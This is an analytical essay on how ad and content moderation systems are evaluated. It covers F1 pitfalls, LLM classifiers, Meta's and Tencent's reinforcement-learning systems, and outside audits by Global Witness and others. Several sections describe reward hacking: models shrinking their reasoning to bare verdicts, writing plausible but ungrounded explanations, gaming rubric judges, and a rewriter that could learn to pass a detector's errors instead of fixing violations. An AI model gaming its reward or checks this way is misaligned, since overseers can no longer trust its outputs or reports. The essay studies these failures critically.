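F1 depends on which group of ads researchers calculate it for. The hypothetical classifier with 95% recall and 49% precision on violating ads has an F1 of 65% on them. On permitted ads, which it nearly always gets right, its F1 is above 99%.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) used F1 to measure how well language models spot advertising by influencers. The researchers collected 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers on a Dutch register: 592 openly disclosed ads, 127 hidden ads and 424 ordinary posts. Experts separated the hidden ads from the ordinary posts, and the researchers deleted tags such as "#ad" from the disclosed ads. Each model had to decide whether a post was an ad under the Dutch advertising codes and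 explain its answer. One version of the prompt only named the codes, another included their full text, and the longest added the official explanatory notes.

Including the text of the codes mostly didn't help, though it should have if the models were applying them. Given only the codes' names, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model correctly classified 87% of the hidden ads. That fell to 79% with the full text and 76% with the notes as well. Its accuracy on ordinary posts rose slightly, from 90% to 92%, so the text seems to have made the model less likely to label any post an ad. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite correctly classified between 91% and 93% of the hidden ads with every prompt.

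The legal text did improve the explanations. About 80% of them cited no article of the codes when the text was left out, but almost all cited at least one when it was included, and reviewers with legal training rated these as more helpful. But a senior legal scholar who studied four explanations written with the fullest prompt found that they skipped conditions in the codes' definition of advertising and cited irrelevant articles. A platform that judged such a system by its explanations could therefore think the system was following the rule more closely, even though its verdicts were no better.

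Gui and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely on promotional language and other cues from their training data. That fits the results, but the text of the codes might also have helped little because the models had already learned its rough content. The posts make it hard to tell which explanation is right. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an F1 of 88%, compared with 93% for the best language model. More than 90% of the ads tagged another account, such as a brand's, compared with 13% of ordinary posts. Based on the published counts, labeling every post with such a tag an ad would give an F1 of 92%.

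A model could score high on these posts by only looking for tags instead of applying the law, though this doesn't prove that the models did so. The language models did more than count words. On 95 posts that the experts found difficult, gemini-2.5-flash-lite reached 77% to 80%, while the word-frequency classifier reached only 57%. All the models in the study were small, and they saw only text, although much of the evidence of sponsorship on Instagram is in the pictures.

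A more direct test is to keep the text the same and change the rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, did this with four language models and four sets of online comments, posts and chats. One rule covered offensive wording, a second covered the author's harmful intent, and a third covered practical detail that would help someone cause harm. A model that ignored the rule and judged only how harmful a text seemed could still look competent. In the paper's illustration, such a model judges two of three texts correctly under each of two rules, but only one correctly under both.

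The models tended to give too much weight to wording, often flagging jokes and quotations, and to miss violations that depended on intent or practical detail. On posts about subjects such as drugs and self-harm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 90% of wording violations, but only 30% of intent violations and 20% of practical-detail violations. Its accuracy on the intent and practical-detail rules was still 93% and 98%, because few posts broke them. Llama 3.1, an older open model, found 67% of intent violations and 99% of practical-detail violations, but wrongly flagged many more posts.

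These figures depend on another set of labels made by a model. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six factors, such as offensive wording and neutrality, and fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts. On one dataset, the verdicts matched labels derived from the original labels 86% of the time for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for practical detail. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be errors in the labels, especially under the rules where the models did worst. The pattern still matters for ad review because a scam can use the same words as an honest offer.

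The number of rules in a prompt can also change a verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that language models were less likely to flag a violation of a rule when the prompt contained the full set of rules than when it contained that rule alone. The study covered 57 rules, none specific to advertising. If the same happens with ad policies, a platform that saves money by checking all its policies in one prompt would have fewer violations in its distilled labels.

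### Detecting misleading ads at Meta

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a Meta system in which the wording of the rule, the source of the labels and the choice of score all affect the result. One model writes separate summaries of an ad and its landing page (the web page the ad links to). A second model decides whether the ad is misleading using only those summaries and a description of the policy, so anything the summaries leave out can't affect its decision. Training rewards the first model when the second model's decision matches the label.

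Ahmed and colleagues define an ad as misleading if the landing page contradicts or misrepresents its claims, or fails to deliver on them. Their published prompt for the second model is narrower. It defines a link as misleading only if the page is "NOT semantically related" to what the ad promises, and the two are related if they share "the same central topic, offer, or intent". If an ad promises a free phone and the page sells that phone at full price, the page contradicts the ad, but the link isn't misleading under the prompt because both are about the same phone.

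An ad for a fake investment scheme that links to the scheme's own website would also pass. It might even pass under the broader definition, which treats an ad as legitimate if the landing page is consistent with it. Neither wording covers whether the claims are true, so a different policy, such as Meta's fraud rule, would have to stop the scam. The fake Ronaldo ad promoted Plinko but linked to a different game, so the verdict could depend on whether the model identified the topic as Plinko or gambling apps. Training may widen the rule in practice because the model learns from labels as well as its prompt.

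Most of the roughly 120,000 training labels were distilled from a larger model, and a small number came from people. Ahmed and colleagues expect the distilled labels to contain errors. They tested the system on about 2,000 other ads with labels that specialists had corrected, and weighted each ad by their estimate of how common its kind is in practice. The test can therefore reveal some mistakes that the system copied from the larger model, but not violations that the specialists also labelled as legitimate.

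Ahmed and colleagues compared the finished system with an untrained model that read the ad and landing page directly and reasoned step by step. F1 on legitimate ads rose from 64.1% to 79.3%, and F1 on misleading ads from 91.8% to 93.7%. However, recall on misleading ads fell from 96.7% to 93.3%, so the share missed roughly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.7%. The published precision and recall imply that about 77% of the weighted test set was misleading, which gives these results per 1,000 ads:

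| | Untrained model | Finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading ads caught | 747 | 720 |
| Misleading ads missed | 25 | 52 |
| Legitimate ads passed | 119 | 184 |
| Legitimate ads wrongly blocked | 109 | 44 |

The finished system wrongly blocked about 65 fewer legitimate ads but missed 27 more misleading ones, so total errors fell from 134 to 96. The improvement in F1 looks much larger for legitimate ads because they are the smaller group, so each mistake affects their score more. The finished system passed more ads, and 22% of those it passed were misleading, up from 17%.

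Ahmed and colleagues chose F1 on legitimate ads as their main metric because false alarms would block legitimate advertisers. The untrained model wrongly blocked almost half of the legitimate ads. Each misleading ad that passes lowers F1 by reducing precision on legitimate ads, but fewer wrongful blocks can offset this, so F1 could rise by 15 points while the number of misleading ads getting through doubled.

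Misleading ads are surely much rarer in advertising generally than in this test, which may have used ads that already looked suspicious. If 1% of ads were misleading and the system's error rates stayed the same, its precision on misleading ads would be about 5%, not the reported 94%. A score from this test therefore can't show how the system would perform if it reviewed every ad.

All the trained systems in the comparison, including the new method, missed a larger share of misleading ads than the untrained ones did. The new method still improved on ordinary training with the same labels. It wrongly blocked 19% of legitimate ads, compared with 26% for ordinary training, and its miss rate was almost the same as ordinary training's 6.6%. One possible reason for the extra misses is that 55% of the training examples were legitimate, compared with about 23% of the weighted test set, which could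 have made the trained models more likely to pass an ad.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained a version without any real misleading ads. Another model generated the violations by altering summaries of legitimate ads and their landing pages, for instance so that the two contradicted each other. This version reached an F1 of 93.6% on misleading ads, almost the same as the version trained on real ones. A platform could use this approach to start enforcing a new policy before it had collected examples. But if generated violations are enough to do well on the test, the test probably consists largely of mismatches that a language model can already generate. A good score would then be weak evidence that the system would catch a new kind of deception.

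## Training experiments: models rewarded for matching a label or passing a classifier

Part of Meta's system for misleading ads learned by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the best-rewarded ones more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward *R* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

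advantage = (*R* − μ) / σ.

With a label-matching reward, *R* is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. If six of eight answers match, each of those six gets an advantage of about +0.6, and each of the other two gets about −1.7. The reasoning before the verdict doesn't affect the reward, so a careful argument and a lucky guess that reach the same verdict get the same reward. If the label is wrong, the model gets the reward by repeating the mistake. Both problems can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

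Ahmed and colleagues trained one of their comparison models with only this reward. It missed 10% of misleading ads, the highest share of any system, but wrongly blocked 18% of legitimate ones, the lowest share. Errors in the distilled labels could explain the misses, since Ahmed and colleagues expect such errors to affect reinforcement learning in particular, but so could the mix of training examples.

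In Ahmed and colleagues' system, one model summarises an ad and a second model reaches a verdict from the summary. The first model is rewarded when that verdict matches the label, so it could earn the reward by inventing details that point to the labelled verdict. Ahmed and colleagues describe an extra reward for summaries that are faithful to the ad, but they gave it no weight because they considered the label reward sufficient when combined with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Their main results measure verdicts but not the accuracy of the summaries.

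### What happened to the reasoning at Meta

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues examined the reasoning more closely. They trained open Qwen models on three moderation tasks taken from Meta's production data. They don't name the policies or say that the tasks involved ads. Their sample prompt includes an account's name, biography, country and follower count.

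Meta uses reinforcement learning partly because expert labels are scarce. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then train for about two months before producing a few hundred labels a week, and each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and increases labelling costs at least tenfold. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary supervised training on tens of thousands.

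Liu and colleagues reduced the number of training examples further by asking an untrained model about each one six times and keeping only those where its answers differed. Training on these 61 examples gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. With so few examples, six wrong labels would be a tenth of the training set. The selection also drops every example that the model got wrong all six times. Some of these may be labelling errors, but others may be violations that the model doesn't recognise, which are the ones a platform most needs it to learn. Liu and colleagues say that removing such examples consistently helped, but in their published results, removing only those examples lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86.

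When the reward depended mainly on matching the label, performance soon stopped improving. The model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and eventually it gave a brief or empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model took a shortcut to the label instead of learning more about the task.

Liu and colleagues also used other models to check how often the reasoning departed from the facts in the policy. This error rate fell during training, but they attribute the drop largely to shorter output, which contains fewer statements that could be wrong. If each statement has a 5% chance of being false, an explanation with 20 statements has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, while one with three statements has a 14% chance, even though the model is no more accurate. Counting errors per statement would avoid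 this problem.

Training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning kept its reasoning orderly, but factual errors became more common. Because it was rewarded for matching the label, the model wrote plausible explanations that supported the right verdict but weren't grounded in the policy. If a platform showed these explanations to human reviewers, the reviewers could mistake them for evidence.

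Shorter reasoning doesn't prove reward hacking, however. *GenCLS++* (2025) also reports that answers can shorten rapidly when models learn classification by reinforcement learning, and that including a rationale didn't seem to improve performance. If the reasoning never helped, dropping it removes the explanation without making the classifications worse.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, found evidence for both views in four human-labelled tasks at Netflix, such as deciding whether a user's query broke sensitivity guidelines. Asking a leading commercial model to reason made it slightly worse on three of the four. But when they trained a small Qwen model with a label-matching reward, its reasoning shortened sharply after about 70 steps, and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each verdict) on the query task fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Before training,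 the same model had scored 0.748 without reasoning, so it seems to have lost the benefit of reasoning. A Mistral model improved on all four tasks under the same training, so the damage depends on the model.

Reasoning can also make a threshold less useful. The model usually states its conclusion while reasoning, before it gives its formal verdict, so the probability attached to that verdict tends to be close to 0 or 1. Few scores fall in between, so changing the threshold does little to adjust the balance between missed violations and wrongful blocks. On one of Meta's tasks, a model with its threshold set for 90% precision found only 5% of violations. Recall rose to 59% at the same precision when Liu and colleagues had the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then give a final verdict. On another task, averaging the probabilities from several separate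 attempts raised recall by 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Rewarding more than the verdict

Liu and colleagues' main remedy was a composite reward:

*R* = α₁*A* + α₂*F* + α₃*L* + α₄*Q*.

*A* rewards a verdict that matches the label, *F* rewards the expected format, and *L* rewards reasoning within a target range of lengths. *Q* scores the reasoning against a rubric, with criteria such as whether it compared two profile pictures correctly. Another model or people can apply the rubric. The four weights are 0.25 each.

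If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a response with the wrong verdict and full marks for everything else earns 0.75, while one with the correct verdict and format but short, poor reasoning earns only 0.5. A good rubric should make high-scoring wrong verdicts rare, because reasoning that applies the policy correctly will seldom lead to the wrong verdict, but this depends on the grader noticing the mistake in the reasoning.

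Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the reward on one task. The ranges in brackets are their uncertainty intervals.

| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | Plus length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | Plus length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
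| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | Plus length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | Plus length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward raised F1 by 12 points on one model and 13 on the other. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the improvement may still be real. Even with the full reward, nearly half of the items the models flagged were permitted. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.87 on the same task in the experiment with 677 examples, which suggests that these scores depend heavily on the set-up. The differences between rewards are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

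Meta's length reward helped one model but not the other. The Netflix experiments suggest why rewarding length is risky. When Dong and colleagues rewarded every extra word, their model wrote gibberish until it reached the maximum length, and its score on the query task fell from 0.805 before training to 0.210. When they instead penalised answers below a target length, the model wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Finally, they rewarded length only up to a limit and only when the verdict was correct, which raised the score to 0.851. Under Meta's formula, a wrong verdict can still earn the length reward.

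### Whether a rubric is a new proxy

A rubric score given by a judge model is a proxy for quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by appealing to the biases, for instance by making answers longer when the judge favours length.

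*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared the model that judged answers during training with a panel of three stronger models, all using the same rubrics for medical and scientific questions. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, the share of criteria it newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. An ad-review rubric might require the reasoning to identify an ad's main claim and check it against the landing page, and a judge could give credit for the first part alone.

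A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After training with it, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and only about 9% to errors or things to avoid. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it can go wrong, and people who write ad policies face the same difficulty.

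In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split during training on medical questions. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at about 31% and then declined. If the training judge were just consistently too generous, its scores would be higher throughout, but the other judge's score wouldn't fall. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so the model couldn't rely on the same criteria every time. On scientific questions, leaving out about half of the criteria helped only partly, reducing the drop from the peak to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without it. Both studies used other models, not people, as their reference.

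These results complicate an observation by Liu and colleagues, who found that the rubric score kept rising after the accuracy reward had levelled off. They took this as a sign that the model was still learning about the task, but it could also have been learning to produce answers that the training judge scores highly. Their F1 gains are better evidence, because F1 compares verdicts with labels and doesn't depend on the rubric's judge, though the quality of the reasoning is less certain.

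Systems built for ads also reward reasoning. *BLM-Guard* (2026) does so with a policy-based critique scored by a model. *RAVEN++* (2025) found that weak constraints on reasoning in an earlier system could produce inconsistent explanations, so it uses several rewards to make them more reliable. It makes sense to test these systems' verdicts against labels, but their explanations also need checking if reviewers or advertisers will rely on them.

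### Using an ad detector as the reward

*R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system from July 2026 that rewrites the speech and on-screen text of rejected video ads. Its purpose is legitimate, since platforms reject millions of ads a day, advertisers often struggle with complicated rules, and an honest business may need to change only a few exaggerated phrases. The platform also gets more ads to run.

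The system covers four kinds of violation: statistical claims, absolute claims, superlatives, and misleading exaggeration of what a product does. Chen and colleagues first trained a Qwen model on rewrites that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had helped to produce, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

*R* = λ₁*F* + λ₂*C* + *C*(λ₃*E* + λ₄*H*).

- *F* rewards output in the required format.
- *C* is 1 if the platform's own violation detector passes the rewritten text, and 0 otherwise.
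- *E* is 1 if the model edits no more than a set number of sentences, and falls towards 0 as it edits more.
- *H* is a language model's rating of whether the edits are fluent and keep the ad's meaning.

In the first stage of training, the weights λ₁ to λ₄ are 0.3, 5, 0 and 0, so almost all of the reward comes from passing the detector. In the second stage, they are 0.1, 5, 0.4 and 0.5, so a correctly formatted rewrite receives between 5.1 and 6 if it passes and only 0.1 if it fails. Multiplying *E* and *H* by *C* prevents the model from being rewarded for light editing or good prose on an ad that still fails. Chen and colleagues included this condition to prevent reward hacking, and it does prevent that form of it, but it can't protect against errors in *C* itself.

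They then added the parts of the reward one at a time and tested each version. The last column is the share of ads that were both compliant and coherent.

| Training | Compliant | Sentences edited per ad | Coherent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 82.6% | 7.7 | 87.5% | 72.2% |
| Plus compliance reward | 89.9% | 11.3 | 86.1% | 77.5% |
| Plus edit reward | 83.4% | 6.3 | 88.0% | 73.4% |
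| Plus coherence reward | 83.1% | 6.6 | 92.8% | 77.2% |
| Full system, in two stages | 85.5% | 7.5 | 94.7% | 81.0% |

Training with the compliance reward alone gave the highest compliance rate, but the model edited almost 50% more sentences than it did after supervised training. The full system had a lower compliance rate, but it edited less and produced better prose. It did best on superlatives, at 98.9%, and worst on misleading exaggeration, at 76.2%. One likely reason is that superlatives can be identified from the wording, whereas identifying exaggeration requires knowing what the product can do.

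That difference also affects what the coherence reward encourages, because the reward gives credit for preserving the ad's marketing message. If an honest ad contains one forbidden superlative, the advertiser and the platform both want the message preserved. But when the message itself is false, preserving it keeps the violation in the ad.

### Who decided that the rewritten ads complied

Chen and colleagues define the compliance rate as the percentage of rewritten ads that comply, but they don't say who or what judged compliance. They describe no human check of the final text. The platform's detector is the most likely judge, since it supplied the reward and was already in use. The coherence results have a similar weakness, because Gemini 3 Flash judged coherence both during training and in the test.

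If the detector did the judging, 85.5% is the share of ads that passed it, which may differ from the share that complied with the policy. Suppose the model fixes 80% of ads, and the detector passes 98% of the fixed ads and 10% of the unfixed ones. The reported compliance rate would be 80.4%. If training then taught the model to write unfixed ads that pass 40% of the time, the reported rate would rise to 86.4%, even though the model fixed no more ads than before. The model gets the same reward whether it removes a violation or finds wording that the detector misclassifies. Training can therefore lead it to exploit the detector's errors, much as an opponent does in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, even if everyone involved is honest.

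Work on mathematical proofs shows that a classifier's accuracy can vary with the model whose output it judges. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the verdicts of Lean, a program that checks exactly whether a proof is valid. One classifier correctly judged 82% of the proofs from one model, but only 69% of those from another. The two sets also differed in their theorems, their length and the share of proofs that were valid, any of which could explain the gap. Still, a detector that is accurate on advertisers' own ads may be less accurate on ads that a model has rewritten.

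Milikic and colleagues trained a model to write proofs. They based its rewards on Lean's verdicts when these arrived in time, and otherwise on predictions from a more accurate combination of two models. The model solved 62.2% of test problems on the first attempt, almost the same as the 62.4% for a model trained only on Lean's verdicts. Ad review has no equivalent of Lean, so a platform would need people to supply the reliable verdicts.

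Training against a classifier can also produce real improvements. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a language model's text by filtering its training data, steering its output and rejecting samples that a classifier scored as toxic. Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic on average, but they often disagreed when the classifier still scored text as highly toxic. The strongest methods also made the model worse at writing about marginalised groups.

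Welbl and colleagues also used one classifier to reject outputs and another to score the results, then had at least three people rate each text in a sample. Tencent could similarly ask policy specialists to judge a random sample of ads rewritten before and after reinforcement learning, without seeing the detector's verdicts. If the specialists' judgments showed the same improvement as the detector's verdicts, most of the gain would be real.

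A three-day trial on Tencent's live platform left the question open. The reported compliance rate was 86.5%, compared with 83.9% for the version with only supervised training, and advertisers adopted the new system's rewrites 21% more often. Adoption shows that advertisers found the rewrites acceptable, which matters for a tool meant to help them, but not that viewers would no longer be misled. Chen and colleagues again don't say who or what judged compliance.

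The researchers acknowledge that they optimised the system for one moderation system and a fixed set of rules, so it may adapt poorly if either changes. A change in the rules would be a problem for any rewriting tool. But if a rewritten ad complied with the rules, replacing the detector with a more accurate one shouldn't make it fail. Running the old rewrites through a new detector would therefore be an easy first test, and specialists could then review the ads on which the two detectors disagreed.

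## Test submissions: researchers place ads and record the decisions

Chen and colleagues didn't say who decided that Tencent's rewritten ads complied. Researchers outside a platform can avoid this problem by writing ads that they already know comply with or violate the policy. They submit the ads through advertiser accounts, record whether the platform approves each one, and withdraw any violating ads before they run. They don't need the platform's labels or scores, but they can't see whether software or a person made the decision.

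### Permitted ads that look political

In 2018 Facebook and Google began requiring advertisers to confirm their identity before running election ads in the United States. Facebook's rule also covered "issues of national importance", and the company soon faced complaints that it was blocking ordinary ads, including one for Bush's Beans, a food brand that shares its name with two presidents. The companies' archives couldn't show how common such mistakes were, because they contained only ads that the companies had labelled as political.

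Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) measured the mistakes directly in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*. Their software generated ads for albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate, for Veterans Day parades, and for national parks that people should visit before climate change destroyed them. Seven volunteers, some using foreign currency and internet addresses, posted 477 ads in September and October 2018. The researchers counted an ad as wrongly blocked if the company cited its election rules.

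| Type of ad | Facebook: blocked / submitted | Google: blocked / submitted |
|---|---|---|
| National parks | 7 / 40 | 0 / 40 |
| Veterans Day parades | 2 / 41 | 0 / 41 |
| Music albums | 1 / 157 | 0 / 158 |
| Total | 10 / 238 | 0 / 239 |

Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the ads overall, but 11% of those for parks and parades. Its reviewers or software may have reacted to topics such as climate change and the military, whatever the ad was promoting.

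Some of these ads may also not have been clearly permitted. Facebook's rule covered social issues such as climate change, so a reviewer who read the rule broadly might have stopped a park ad. Matias and colleagues designed the ads with election lawyers. They appealed two of the ten blocks, and Facebook reversed both. Whether the other eight ads were permitted depends on the researchers' reading of the policy.

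Google's perfect result is harder to interpret, since a system that approved every ad would have done equally well. Matias and colleagues suggest that Google may have barely enforced its policy, used narrower internal rules, or been more accurate than Facebook. Submitting ads that broke the policy would have helped distinguish these explanations. The researchers ruled that out partly because US law bars non-profit universities like theirs from campaigning for candidates.

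Most of the gap between Facebook and Google may come from their written policies rather than the accuracy of their reviews. Google didn't count ads about social issues as political, so the park and parade ads weren't close to breaking its rule. The album ads were a fairer comparison because both companies restricted ads for candidates, and on those ads Facebook made one mistake and Google made none.

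### Election disinformation

Global Witness, a campaign group, has run the opposite test several times, using ads that platforms should reject. Before the European elections of June 2024, the group submitted 16 ads in Ireland to each of three platforms (Global Witness, 2024). Each ad was a short video of black text on a coloured background that made a claim, for example that people could vote by text message. The group scheduled the ads for a distant date, allowed at least 48 hours for review, and withdrew them before anyone saw them.

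The table combines this test with similar ones, including a German test of hate speech by Ekō, an organisation that campaigns against corporate power.

| Test | Platform | Submitted | Approved | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, February–March 2024 (English, Hindi and Telugu) | YouTube | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Ireland, May 2024 (English) | TikTok | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| | YouTube | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| | X | 16 | 0 | 16 |
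| United Kingdom, before the 2024 general election | TikTok | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | YouTube | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| United States, September 2024 | TikTok | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| | Facebook | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| | YouTube | 8 | 4 (none published without identification) | 4 |
| Ireland, November 2024 (English) | TikTok | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Ireland, November 2024 (Irish) | TikTok | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Germany, February 2025 (German) | X | 10 | 10 | 0 |
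| | Meta | 10 | 5 | 5 |

TikTok approved all 16 ads in the first Irish test. It told Global Witness that its systems had correctly flagged them as possibly political and sent them for further review, where one human moderator approved them by mistake. If so, the failure was in human review rather than in the classifier, and the 16 approvals were closer to one error than to 16 separate ones. TikTok said it had retrained the moderator and changed how it reviews ads that may be political.

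Global Witness' *TikTok still approving election disinformation ads in Ireland* (2024) describes a second test six months later. TikTok did much better in English, even though the new ads used lightly disguised spelling. It still approved more than half of the ads in Irish, a language for which it had reported having no dedicated moderators. TikTok agreed that all the ads broke its policies and said it had investigated why some got through.

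Each Irish ad was a translation of an English one, so comparing the ads pair by pair is more informative than comparing the totals. Three claims passed in both languages, five passed only in Irish, and none passed only in English. If language made no difference, all five mismatches would favour the same language about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

TikTok could also pass these tests without identifying disinformation. It bans all political advertising, including true statements about an election, so its reviewers only had to recognise that the ads were political. A platform that allows political ads would have to work out that the claims were false.

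Global Witness tested YouTube's ad review in India with Access Now, a digital rights group. Global Witness' *Votes will not be counted* (2024) reports that YouTube approved all 48 ads (16 messages, each in three languages). Google replied that the ads had passed only an initial technical check and that the researchers had deleted them "before our remaining enforcement reviews could take place". The groups answered that YouTube had approved the ads for publication, and that in a fast-moving election campaign the harm is done once an ad goes live.

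Global Witness argues that platforms enforce their rules better in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America. It cites tests from 2022 in which YouTube rejected every ad in the United States but approved every ad in Brazil. In its British test, Global Witness (2024) found that TikTok and YouTube rejected all the ads or suspended the accounts.

YouTube approved 16 English ads in India but stopped 14 of 16 in Ireland, so language alone can't explain its results. Some of the gap could come from review time, because Global Witness allowed up to a day in India and at least two days in Ireland, which gave Google's later checks longer to act. Many of the messages also differed. Submitting the same messages in both countries, with the same waiting time, would be a better test of unequal treatment.

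The American results show how a platform can stop an ad without judging its content. Oremus (2024) reports that Global Witness neither declared its ads as political nor verified its identity. Fortune (2024) reports that YouTube approved four of the eight ads but did not publish any without identification. An identity check would stop an advertiser who refused to give a name, but a verified advertiser could still make the same false claims.

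TikTok told Fortune that it had incorrectly approved four ads "during the first stage of moderation" and that none had run. Meta objected to the small sample size, according to Inquirer's *TikTok, FB approve ads with US elections disinfo, study says*.

### Hate speech and extremist ads

Ekō's ads contained slurs, calls for violence against Muslims and Jews, and AI-generated pictures of burning synagogues and people in a gas chamber. Most of the content was probably illegal in Germany, according to Heise's *Before the election*. Kowatek's *Meta, X approved ads containing violent anti-Muslim, antisemitic hate speech* reports that X approved all ten ads and Meta approved five.

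Even Meta's five rejections are weak evidence that it recognised the hate speech. Swindle reports in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* that, according to Ekō, Meta rejected them as possible political ads. The rejections were correct, but Meta might have approved the same ads from an advertiser with permission to run political ads. Facebook's political rule had also stopped the harmless park ads in 2018, so researchers who record only rejections could mistake a lucky match for an accurate reading of the policy.

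Earlier tests by Global Witness had even worse results. *Extreme and violent anti-LGBTQ+ hate approved for publication* reports that in Ireland in 2023, YouTube and TikTok each approved all ten ads containing violent hatred of LGBTQ+ people. In December 2023, Global Witness described a South African test of 40 ads in four languages that called women vermin or urged people to beat and kill them. Meta and TikTok approved all 40 within 24 hours. YouTube also approved them all, even though an automated review flagged 21.

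### The same image as an ad and as a post

In *Pay-to-Play* (2025), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, compared how Meta reviews ads with how it reviews ordinary posts. The group found more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved and shown over the previous year, with over 8 million views in the European Union. Many promoted dubious sexual-enhancement products or hook-up sites. The researchers then uploaded many of the same images as ordinary posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta quickly removed them.

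In Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025), Meta replied that it bans nudity and sexual activity in both ads and posts, that it was removing the ads, and that "bad actors are constantly evolving their tactics".

The comparison uses the same image in both cases, and Meta's rule covers both uses, so the different verdicts can't come from a gap in the written policy or a general inability to recognise these images. New tactics don't explain much either, unless they involved some part of the ad other than the image. The cause could be a different classifier, a higher threshold for ads, or signals such as the advertiser's account history. Meta may also have improved its software between the two upload dates.

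Meta's two systems can also differ in the other direction. For example, Meta disabled the Ronaldo ad but left up the post it came from.

AI Forensics concludes that Meta exempts paying advertisers from rules it applies to ordinary users. The re-uploads alone don't establish that, because the researchers started with images that had already passed ad review. If ad review and post moderation each missed 5% of pornographic images, and their mistakes were independent, 95% of the images that got through as ads would be rejected as posts, even though the two systems were equally strict. Starting with images that had passed moderation as posts would make ad review look stricter.

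Submitting new images to both systems would remove this bias. The existing result still means that Meta already had software or reviewers able to catch many of these images. Meta would probably have stopped them if it had checked ads the same way it checked posts.

### Small samples and early withdrawal

Meta has a point about sample size. One approval out of eight is compatible with a true approval rate of about 2% to 47%, even if the ads were a random sample of their kind. But a small test can still rule out very good performance. If Meta caught 95% of ads like Ekō's and judged each one independently, it would approve five or more out of ten in only about one in 16,000 tests.

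That calculation assumes the decisions are independent, which is doubtful. One mistake by TikTok's single moderator could lead to 16 approvals, and one correct decision can lead to an account suspension that blocks the whole set of ads. X halted all 16 Irish ads and made the account ineligible to advertise. It might have recognised every false claim, or it might have distrusted the account. Submitting a harmless ad from a similar account would help show which.

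Tests would also be more useful if they combined permitted and violating ads on the same subject, which neither Matias and colleagues nor Global Witness did. Researchers could then measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. For example, a platform that blocked every mention of voting would stop many of the ads in Global Witness's election tests, but it would also stop official reminders to register.

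Withdrawing violating ads protects the public, but it also prevents later checks. TikTok says it may review an ad again after it reaches a certain number of views, after users report it, or as part of a random sample. To test checks on live ads, Global Witness ran a harmless ad on TikTok reading "It's an election year!", which broke the platform's ban on political advertising. It got more than 12,000 views in less than an hour. In November 2024, TikTok also let an Irish-language ad with the correct election date go live. Violations can therefore reach viewers, though a later check might treat a harmless slogan differently from a call for violence.

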